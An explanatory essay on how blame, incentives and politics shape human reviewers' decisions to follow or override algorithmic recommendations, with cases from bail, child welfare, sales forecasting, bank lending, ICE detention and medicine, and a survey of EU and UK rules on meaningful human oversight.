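If errors after following advice and errors after overriding it bring equal blame, a reviewer who wants to minimize blame will override advice that they think has more than a 50% chance of being wrong. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible would use the same threshold. If errors after overriding bring three times as much blame, the threshold rises to 75%, and the reviewer will follow some advice that they think is probably wrong. If errors after following bring nine times as much blame, the threshold falls to 10%, and the reviewer will override advice that they think has an 85% chance of being right.

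### A penalty for disagreeing

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, developed a mathematical model of the case in which a failed override brings the most blame. One of their examples is a judge who can make a safe decision (detaining a defendant) or a risky one (release). Detaining someone who would have behaved well has a cost of c₁, and releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime has a cost of c₂. The judge also suffers an extra penalty, Δ, if the algorithm recommended detention and the release goes wrong. After such a recommendation, the judge will release the defendant only if the probability of misconduct is no higher than

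c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If both costs are 1 and there is no penalty, the judge would release anyone whose risk is 50% or less. A penalty of 2 makes a failed override three times as bad as a failed agreement, which lowers the limit to 25%. By the formula above, the judge must now be at least 75% sure that the algorithm is wrong. A defendant with a 40% risk stays in jail, even though release would be the better decision at the original costs.

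McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the damage with a simple example. The judge and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant misbehaves if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention if its own number is above one half. If both types of error have a weight of 1, a judge deciding alone is wrong 25% of the time, and one who uses the recommendation well is wrong 12.5% of the time. A penalty of 2 raises this to about 14%, because the judge relies less on their own number. An unlimited penalty raises it to about 19%.

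The recommendation still helps in this example, but McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations judges would do better with no recommendation at all. The penalty does the most harm in hard cases, where a mistake is likely whatever the judge decides and agreeing with the algorithm avoids the extra blame. They suggest having the algorithm recommend detention less often, or return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain, so that the judge has nothing to disagree with.

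McLaughlin and Spiess also offer a psychological explanation for judges' reluctance to override a recommendation, in which people treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains. A judge who reacts this way would hesitate to override even if nobody else could find out, so the model does not show that fear of blame causes the reluctance.

Weitzner's model gives the opposite ranking of the two errors. In the worked example, the manager thought better of a worker who overrode the algorithm and was wrong than of one who agreed with it and was wrong. Both rankings are plausible, because a manager deciding whom to promote looks for signs of skill, while a lawyer investigating a disaster asks why somebody ignored a warning.

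### Shading a forecast towards the safer mistake

Someone who produces a number can avoid blame by moving it towards the error that people resent less. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. He argues that people hardly notice when they carry an umbrella for nothing but get angry when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. The US government's National Weather Service made forecasts that were much closer to the true frequencies, so the limits of weather science probably don't explain the exaggeration.

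A sales forecaster can do something similar. If the company blames the forecaster three times as much for each missing unit as for each surplus one, the forecaster can minimize expected blame by entering a number that has a 75% chance of being high enough. The British retailer's staff also entered high numbers, but often to keep the shelves full. If each missing unit also costs the company three times as much as each surplus one, a forecaster would enter the same number whether they were protecting the company or themselves.

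### Following a score to stay out of trouble

Reviewers may also get into trouble for overriding an algorithm even when the override is correct. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes this at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where the researchers spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call workers and four supervisors. A risk score of 18 or more out of 20 leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it and writes an explanation.

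Staff knew that an analytics team discussed the number of these overrides at monthly meetings. Nobody was sure what rate was acceptable, but some felt they had exceeded it in certain months. One interviewee described reports with only a minor allegation but a high score because of the family's history. Call workers would ask whether they really had to send such a case for investigation. The interviewee helped them decide, knowing that the analytics team was watching and that staff could be accused of ignoring the tool. Some workers said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgment.

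Workers often had specific reasons for doubting a score. They noticed, for example, that scores rose when separated parents kept reporting each other, whether or not the child was in danger. Despite the pressure to agree with the scores, staff still overrode some, including one that seemed high because it counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. This fits the earlier finding by Fogliato and colleagues that workers at this hotline were less likely to follow miscalculated scores. Interviews with 13 people are direct evidence that some of them felt pressure to agree, but cannot show how many decisions that pressure changed.

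The formula needs another term to cover this kind of pressure. If every override brings an amount of trouble K, whether or not it was right, the reviewer will override when

*p* > (B_o + K) ÷ (B_o + B_f)

If B_o and B_f are both 1 and K is 0.5, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. If K is larger than B_f, the reviewer never overrides, even when certain that the algorithm is wrong.

Agreeing with the score could also cause trouble, because a caseworker has to visit every family the hotline sends for investigation. One call worker estimated that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool. Caseworkers had complained to one supervisor about investigations that the supervisor also thought unnecessary. The supervisor found it hard to explain these decisions, since caseworkers do not see the score. When a case had a score of 13 and no rule required an investigation,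 the same supervisor closed it, partly to spare the caseworkers.

Workers could use the written explanations to report possible faults in the tool, but several had given up because the replies mostly told them why the score was right. They believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before. Someone reading the county's records could easily mistake this for growing trust.

In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) studied a later stage, after investigators have confirmed abuse or neglect. Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff members over two years at a non-profit agency in Wisconsin. Caseworkers there fill in CANS, a 104-item questionnaire about a child's needs and strengths. An algorithm uses the answers to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care, and to calculate how much the state pays the foster parents.

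The pressure over these scores came mainly from foster parents, not managers. Some who had received $1,500 for a previous child expected the same for the next one, and a supervisor said that case managers were "being pressured into scoring children higher". Staff often gave in because good foster homes were scarce and they did not want the child to move again. State rules also required staff to use the level of care the algorithm recommended. When it recommended a residential center and none had room, staff changed the scores so they could place the child elsewhere.

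Caseworkers changed the inputs, so the records showed them following the algorithm. Experienced staff taught newcomers how to raise the payments without attracting attention, which suggests that they expected trouble if anyone noticed. But they were also trying to help the children. A program director denied that they were gaming the algorithm and said that staff had always bent policies to make them work for people. Still, some children went to therapy they did not need, and the scores became a poor record of children's mental health.

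### Predictions that oblige the police to act

A prediction can make it harder to justify doing nothing. In *The Practice of Predictive Identification*, Jansen (2024) analyzed 12 interviews with senior and specialist police officers in the Netherlands and the UK as part of a larger study of police data systems. The officers worked with systems that use police records to pick out people who seem likely to commit crimes. Four senior officers thought these systems led the public to expect the police to step in before anything happened. One of them, a district chief, said politicians tend to look for who was responsible after very serious incidents.

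Jansen concludes that predictions give the police an incentive to intervene simply to avoid blame if the predicted crime happens. The incentive could be strong. If ignoring a warning that comes true brought 19 times as much blame as acting on a false one, police who cared only about blame would intervene whenever the risk was above 5%. But Jansen quotes no officer who admitted to intervening for this reason, and partly infers the motive from officers' worries about public expectations.

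Another interview gives more direct evidence that officers care about being able to defend a decision. A senior information officer in the Netherlands knew of people who belonged on a list of serious repeat offenders but were missing because their earlier charges were for crimes that didn't count toward inclusion. The officer chose not to use this outside information, because the fixed criteria were the legal justification for putting anyone on the list, and exceptions would have undermined that justification. This is a respectable reason to leave an output alone, since fixed criteria also protect people from officers who might add names on a hunch.

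### How potential jurors judge doctors

Interviews can show that people fear blame, but not whether others would blame them. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

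In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because courts in Germany rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave. The first row comes from the original experiment and the others from the repeat.

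| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Larger dose, AI agreed | Larger dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In 2020, agreement with the AI raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, each regardless of the other. So when the AI recommends the standard dose, a doctor who wants to avoid blame has two reasons to accept. When it recommends the larger dose, the doctor must choose between agreeing with the AI and giving the usual treatment, and doctors who accepted were rated slightly higher. Some legal scholars had expected the opposite, that malpractice law would make doctors afraid to follow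 unusual advice from an AI.

The later American results have the same pattern, but the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points, about a third as much. Tacconelli and colleagues also changed the wording of the question, so the smaller effect may not reflect a change in public opinion. All three of their groups rated accepting advice to give the standard dose as more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended the larger dose, accepting and rejecting the advice got similar ratings.

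These ratings can give a rough estimate of the threshold if each point below 7 counts as a unit of blame. In the 2020 ratings, a doctor whose AI recommended the standard dose received 3.13 units for wrongly rejecting the advice and 1.23 for wrongly accepting it, which puts the threshold at about 72%. With the 2023 American ratings, it is about 59%. The ratings don't measure damages, but both figures are above 50%, which favors following the AI.

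Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues told more than 1,300 people about radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In the case of a missed brain bleed, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Compared with having no AI, the radiologist was helped only a little by agreeing with one and hurt much more by disagreeing.

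Participants were more forgiving of the radiologist when they knew the AI made mistakes. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleeding, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI is perfect.

The radiologist's procedure also affected blame in a later experiment by the same group, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding that the AI had flagged. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse. Nearly 75% of participants blamed the radiologist when the radiologist had looked at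 the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after it.

The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times, so the extra look didn't help the patient in the story, but participants may have taken it as a sign of care. The experiment cannot show whether a hospital that required two looks would catch more bleeding or only be easier to defend in court.

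Real trials also differ from these experiments. Jurors hear competing experts, and many malpractice claims never reach a jury. Participants knew from the start that the patient had been harmed, whereas a doctor has to consider how likely harm is. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident that the AI's advice is wrong should still reject it, because following it would make harm more likely, and that could outweigh the legal protection.

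### Whether fear of blame changes decisions

The juror experiments are direct evidence about who gets blamed, but they do not show that doctors change their decisions to avoid blame. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a commentary on medical AI, says liability will likely influence whether doctors follow AI advice. In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists were concerned about their legal position when overriding a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. The survey did not measure whether this concern changed their decisions.

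Researchers could test the effect of liability directly by telling a random half of reviewers that they are liable for mistakes and the other half that they are not, then comparing how often each group overrides the same advice. Almog's experiment with freelancers tested the effect of reputation in a similar way.

Researchers have observed how bail judges behave but have only inferred that the judges are avoiding blame. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation reduces judges' liability if the decision turns out badly. Another version of the abstract says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which could include the effort of justifying a disagreement. Angelova and colleagues found that judges' behavior changed before elections, which is closer to a direct test of blame avoidance because public scrutiny increased while the judges stayed the same. But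 a judge who detains more people before an election may also be trying to win votes by looking tough.

### The moral crumple zone

When a decision goes wrong, reviewers can sometimes blame the algorithm, but organizations can also blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this second case in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organization behind it.

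One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A light on the control panel led operators to think that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. Another example is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control. The pilots did make mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

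The Wisconsin caseworkers were in a similar position. Saxena and Guha observe that the caseworkers had to use tools that reduced their discretion and also take responsibility when automated decisions turned out badly for families. A legal duty to keep a human in charge can create the same problem if that person has no time to check the outputs. The radiology experiment offers some support for Elish's idea, since half the participants sided against the radiologist even when the AI had missed the bleeding too. But the lawsuit in the story was against the radiologist, so participants could not blame the hospital or the AI's manufacturer instead.

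Being in a moral crumple zone does not by itself make a reviewer override more or less. If the reviewer gets all the blame for every error, B_o and B_f rise together and the threshold stays at 50%. For the same reason, legal protection for reviewers would change the threshold only if it reduced one kind of blame more than the other. But the more blame reviewers expect, the more they gain from not deciding alone, for example by asking a supervisor to sign or ordering another test. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, believes that fear of disagreeing with AI already leads to unnecessary scans and tests, which patients go through and everyone pays for.

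## Serving a department or a political message

A company's sales forecast affects how much its factory makes, how high it sets its sales targets and whether its annual plan looks achievable. Each department can therefore want a particular number, regardless of what it expects to happen. Sales staff gain from a low forecast because it usually gives them a target they can beat. Operations staff are safer with a high one because they are held responsible for shortages. Executives who have promised the board 10% growth want the forecast to match.

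Mello (2009), in *The Impact of Sales Forecast Game Playing on Supply Chains*, describes how people deliberately manipulate forecasts for the advantage of a person, a group or the company. SAS's *Gaming the forecast* (2014), a blog post from a company that sells forecasting software, summarizes the seven games that Mello identified:

| Game | What people do | Why they do it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | Keep the forecast above expected sales | To match the company's goals |
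| Filtering | Set the forecast at the amount available to sell | To look accurate when supply is short |
| Hedging | Overestimate sales | To secure extra stock or production capacity |
| Sandbagging | Underestimate sales | To keep targets within reach |
| Spinning | Manipulate the forecast to please its audience | To get a favorable reaction |
| Withholding | Keep current sales figures from colleagues | To postpone criticism |
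| Second guessing | Change the forecast on instinct | To act on their feel for the market |

Second guessing is the least political of these, and it may be the only option for a new product with no sales history. Hedging raises a forecast and sandbagging lowers it, but one salesperson can do both. The blog post jokingly advises sending the high forecast only to supply planners and the low one to sales management.

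Filtering is hard to catch because it makes the forecaster look accurate. Suppose customers want 900 units but the factory can make only 700. The software forecasts 900, a manager changes this to 700, and the company sells all 700. Measured against sales, the software's error is 200 units and the manager's is zero, so the manager's forecast value added is 100%. Yet the software's demand forecast was correct, and the records no longer show that the company could have sold more.

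Correcting for inflated requests can also lead honest staff to inflate theirs. Suppose planners expect sales staff to ask for a fifth more than they need, so they cut every request by a sixth. A salesperson who needs 600 units and asks for 720 gets 600, but an honest colleague who asks for 600 gets only 500. The colleague will probably ask for 720 next time.

Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence asked groups to agree on sales forecasts and gave the members of some groups roles in an imaginary organization. The roles changed the forecasts, and people with roles agreed less with their group's final number. Some of the bias in real companies may therefore come from people sincerely seeing the market from their department's point of view, rather than from cynicism.

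### When senior managers change the forecast

Two surveys suggest how often politics affects forecasts, although both rely on forecasters' accounts of their own companies. About four times as many respondents in Galbraith and Merrill's *The politics of forecasting* (1996) said that political changes had harmed accuracy as said the changes had improved it. These are opinions, and forecasters may be biased when they judge a superior who replaced their forecast.

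In Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 survey, 57% of respondents said that senior management changed their forecasts, and "in 29% of cases" did so without consulting them. If the 29% includes only people whose forecasts management had changed, it is about 17% of all respondents. The percentages come from a working paper with 120 respondents, 115 of whom were attending forecasting conferences in the United States. The published paper has 149 respondents, so the full-sample percentages may differ slightly.

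Fildes and Goodwin think it unlikely that most of these changes reflected knowledge the forecasters lacked, especially when nobody consulted the forecasters. Some cases have an innocent explanation. SAS's *Judgmental adjustments to the forecast* notes that executives may have information they cannot share. Someone who knows about a secret merger could be right to change a forecast but unable to explain why. But secret mergers are rare, and the same post mentions executives who treat the forecast as a target.

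Forecasters also skew numbers without being told to. In the 2007 survey, 93.3% of those asked agreed that their main objective was accuracy, yet 62.7% adjusted forecasts to allow for the different costs of forecasting too high and too low. Among those who thought one error was worse, 64% said it was forecasting too low. An earlier American survey by Sanders and Manrodt found that 70.4% of respondents preferred to forecast too low. According to Fildes and Goodwin, such preferences depend on people's roles and the time of the budget year. A surplus unit costs the company the same no matter who made the forecast, so a preference that varies with the forecaster's role probably partly reflects that person's own interests.

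### Loan officers who changed the inputs

A company might try to end this bargaining by forbidding staff to override the algorithm. The bank whose loan officers re-entered figures to get applications over the cut-off had such a rule. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) covers 5,634 of these officers between May 2008 and June 2010.

The software rated each customer from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off. The officers' volume-based bonus could reach 25% of salary and did not depend on whether customers repaid their loans. The bank also ranked its officers against one another at least once a week.

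In one application from May 2009, a customer asked for €4,000, and the officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. This gave a rating of 12, which failed because the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and lowered the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then corrected the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

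To find out whether such behavior was common, Berg and colleagues used a change in the bank's rules. In January 2009, during the financial crisis, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applications that first received a 12, which would have passed before, now went through the software an average of 0.83 more times. If officers were only fixing typing errors, the number of attempts should not have depended on the cut-off. Applications with ratings much worse than the new cut-off received fewer attempts than before, presumably because officers saw less chance of getting them through.

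The default rates also suggest manipulation. Before the change, 12.15% of the loans that finally received a 14 after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those that needed one or two. For loans that received an 11 after the change, the figures were 10.11% and 7.83%. The difference was significant only at the cut-off, where manipulation would do the most to get a loan approved. Defaults were also more common when officers made attempts in quick succession or lowered a customer's debts and costs. Officers could leave out a debt without the documents they would have needed to add income.

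In the later, published version of the study, Berg and colleagues estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers with poor sales manipulated ratings more near the end of the year. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, provide more direct evidence about pay. They studied a company's controlled experiment that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. The officers approved loans at a 31% higher rate, and the default rate rose by 28%.

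Managers at the European bank kept the old sales targets after making them much harder to reach honestly, though nobody ordered the officers to enter false figures. The bank's main records kept only the last attempt, so they did not reveal the problem. The researchers found the earlier attempts in a risk management system that the bank rarely used. Most loan officers did not know that this system recorded them.

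### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

An organization can also change the algorithm itself. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides which of the immigrants it arrests to detain during their deportation cases. Since 2013 its officers have used the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that rates each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. The program could originally recommend release, detention with the possibility of bond, detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. Whatever the program recommended, a supervisor made the final decision.

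In June 2018 Reuters reported that ICE had removed the "release" recommendation in 2017. The journalist Singer-Vine (2018) quoted the report in a formal request for ICE's records of the change. According to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018), the government said the change brought ICE's processes into line with President Trump's executive order on immigration. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of letting some immigrants go free until their hearings.

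The tool had never recommended release often. It did so in only 0.6% of cases from July 2012 to December 2013, and supervisors frequently overrode even those recommendations. In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, found the tool "not effective" for deciding whom to release, according to The Daily Beast's *Is ICE's 'Risk Tool' Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?*.

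Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules after suing the government. *Manipulating Risk* (2020) shows that officials had been changing them for years. In January 2014, headquarters gave more points for drug possession and lowered the score that counted as a medium risk. It told local offices in a memo that the changes would bring the tool closer to the decisions supervisors were already making and reduce overrides. The records contained no evidence that people with low ratings had committed new crimes after release.

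In February 2015, under President Obama, ICE also tied the rating for absconding to the government's enforcement priorities. Anyone who had entered the country without permission after January 1, 2014, received 14 points, and 9 were enough for a high rating. Family ties and a stable home could take off at most 6 points, leaving 8, which was still a medium risk. Previous absconding did not count under the new rules.

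The same revision ended recommendations of bond, according to Evans and Koulish. An ICE spokesman quoted in the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* said the tool could still make recommendations on bond after the 2017 change. But figures from the New York office support Evans and Koulish's account, because the office set bond in more than 1,100 cases in 2013 and in only one in 2016.

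#### Staff overrides and orders from above

The New York records also help separate what supervisors did from what headquarters did. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that the override rate for people who posed a low risk to the public rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. In June, headquarters removed the release recommendation, and the rate quickly fell. It fell because headquarters had changed the algorithm to match supervisors' decisions, though the override rate alone could suggest that supervisors had begun to trust the algorithm.

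In February the secretary of homeland security had instructed officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever the person's criminal history or risk. Supervisors who used overrides that spring to detain low-risk people may have been obeying that instruction, acting on their own views or protecting themselves from criticism, and the records do not show which.

In 2020 the New York affiliate of the ACLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender group, sued ICE. They alleged that ICE's New York office had a secret policy of detaining nearly everyone and treated the tool's detention recommendations as practically binding. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein compared decisions about people the tool rated as low risks for both danger and absconding. Before June 6, 2017, the office detained 465 of 874 without bond (53%), and afterwards it detained 310 of 322 (96%).

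ICE denied that the policy existed. It said that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, and that more people across the country were missing their hearings. Judge Hellerstein replied that neither fact explained a sudden change in 2017, and that ICE was arresting more people without a criminal background. He found that the plaintiffs could probably prove the policy existed, and ordered the office to stop using stricter standards than it had before June 2017.

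The two sides settled in 2022, and PoliticsNY's *Bronx Defenders Secure Settlement With ICE to End Its Secret Practice* (2022) reports that the agreement guaranteed a fair release assessment. The guarantee may not have lasted, because according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to no one between January 2024 and February 2025.

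### The Hurricane Dorian map

Officials can also misrepresent an algorithm's output to the public without changing the algorithm or the output. On September 1, 2019, President Trump wrote on Twitter that Hurricane Dorian would most likely hit Alabama and several other states harder than expected. The National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, soon announced that the state would see no impact from the storm. On September 4, the president displayed an official forecast map from August 29 in the Oval Office. Someone had extended the storm's possible path into Alabama with a black marker.

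On September 6 the weather service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), released an unsigned statement criticizing the Birmingham forecasters. It said their announcement had been too absolute given the forecast probabilities at the time.

Two official inquiries into the statement published their findings in 2020. The National Academy of Public Administration, which investigated on NOAA's behalf, found that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its former communications director, Julie Kay Roberts, had violated NOAA's scientific integrity policy. One reason was that they had not involved the Birmingham office in drafting the statement. The inspector general of the Commerce Department, to which NOAA belongs, found that the department had led a flawed process after the White House became involved, and that the statement undercut the forecasters and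 could damage public trust in them.

NOAA's criticism had some basis. Earlier forecasts had shown a small chance of strong winds in part of Alabama, and "no impact" is a stronger claim than "very unlikely". But the agency could have corrected that claim by publishing the probability. Its statement also did not correct the president's "most likely", which was much further from the forecasts than "no impact" was.

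The Birmingham forecasters had not changed an output for political reasons, so a review of forecasters' adjustments would have missed the problem. Their superiors' statement could still influence later forecasts, because staff who have seen colleagues publicly rebuked may word the next warning more cautiously.

### What elected officials may decide

A defender of the government could argue that voters elect politicians to make this kind of choice. An algorithm may estimate that someone has a 20% chance of missing a hearing, but it cannot determine whether 20% is too high. That depends on how much harm a missed hearing does compared with locking up someone who would have attended. Elected officials have a better claim to make that judgment than the programmers who built the tool.

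The argument is sound as far as it goes. Let *p* be the probability that a person will miss a hearing and *t* the highest risk the government is willing to accept. The decision rule is then to detain the person if

*p* > *t*

Suppose one government sets *t* at 30% and its successor lowers it to 10%. A person with a 20% risk would be released under the first government and kept in detention under the second. The prediction is the same, and critics of the new policy can see what changed and who is responsible.

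The second government could get the same result by keeping *t* at 30% and reporting the person's risk as 40%, but this would hide the policy. Supervisors and the public would think the person was more dangerous, when the government had only become less tolerant of risk. A later government that wanted to restore the old policy would have to find out which numbers were false. An executive who sets a sales target and calls it a forecast misleads the factory's staff in the same way.

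Even after an election, officials face limits on changing the rule. Hellerstein explains that American agencies may change a policy if they give reasons, but may not abandon one silently. Immigration law also requires an individual decision in cases like those in New York. ICE's lawyers argued only that no policy of detaining everyone existed, not that such a policy would be legal.

Predictions involve value judgments too. Somebody has to decide which offenses count as a danger to the public, and reasonable people disagree about drug possession. But once officials have defined the event, they can check the predictions against what happens. If the tool gives a group of people a 20% risk of missing a hearing, about 20% of those released should miss it. An election doesn't change whether that estimate is accurate. The check becomes nearly impossible if the government detains almost everyone,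 because too few people are released to measure the rate.

By this standard, the less famous changes to ICE's tool were in one way worse than the removal of "release". In 2014 and 2015 officials altered the risk ratings themselves, so that a recent arrival with a family and a stable home could no longer be rated a low risk for absconding. ICE did not announce the 2017 removal, and the government confirmed it only after reporters asked, but it left the ratings unchanged. The tool still rated some people as low risks, though it no longer recommended releasing them, and those ratings later allowed the court to see that the New York office was detaining nearly all of them.

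## Human oversight in public agencies

A supervisor at ICE made the final decision in every case the detention tool rated, and the New York office still detained nearly everyone. Many public agencies now work the same way, with an algorithm recommending and an official deciding. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government, from the White House's national policy framework to new state bills. European and British law also specify, at least roughly, what the reviewer must be able to do.

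### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, border control and welfare. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that these people will be responsible for detecting errors, discriminatory outcomes and other outputs that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 gives no test for whether a particular reviewer can do this demanding job.

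Agencies do not have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them until December 2, 2027, for systems in sensitive areas such as welfare and policing, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A decision with enough human involvement falls outside this restriction, so regulators have had to decide how much is enough. In 2017 Europe's data-protection authorities said in joint guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

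The largest recent penalty went to a private company, Uber. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority acted after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's system could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber said it would appeal. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 of the GDPR, which also covers public agencies, as one of the legal grounds.

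Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* classes a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A similar test for law-enforcement bodies, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), came fully into force on February 5, 2026.

The British data-protection regulator, the ICO, explains the test in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

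- assess the decision while it is still possible to change it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

A human should review every decision about a person, since occasional spot checks are not enough, and the organization should record how the human was involved. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. Arnold & Porter expects in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) that courts will have to take the finished code into account. On November 13, 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

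British agencies can therefore choose between two kinds of human review. If an official is meaningfully involved before the decision, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Otherwise the agency must offer safeguards, including what the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls human intervention, which lets a person affected by a decision ask for someone to look at it again. An agency that wants to avoid these safeguards has a reason to make its reviewers look involved. Individual staff who make changes for show also want to look involved, but here the whole organization benefits.

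Organizations can also misjudge their own reviews. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examined how employers use automated recruitment tools and found that most believed their hiring managers made the decisions. In one case study, the tool rated candidates green, amber or red, and the manager had been trained to review every score. The manager studied the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A welfare office that checked approvals carefully but only glanced at refusals would have the same problem, and would fail to protect the people who most needed a review.

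### Does human oversight legitimize bad tools?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies and identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore leave a faulty tool's problems in place while making it easier for an agency to adopt the tool.

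Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly flags many honest claimants as frauds. If the software decided alone, critics could demand that the office prove it was accurate. Once an official has to approve each flag, both the office and the vendor can say that the software only gives advice. When an honest claimant loses benefits, they can blame the official, who is then in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

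In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula, when sentencing offenders. It required warnings about the score's limitations and said it expected judges to use their discretion. If judges are poor at spotting a bad score, their discretion protects defendants much less than the court assumed.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites experimental research by Sele and Chugunova (2024), which suggests that people use AI more readily when a human is in the loop, but that accuracy may fall. Green fears roughly this combination.

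Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Human oversight can serve purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their side and take responsibility for the decision, even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the software. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't justify rubber-stamping, because an official who never considers the case hasn't heard anyone's side.

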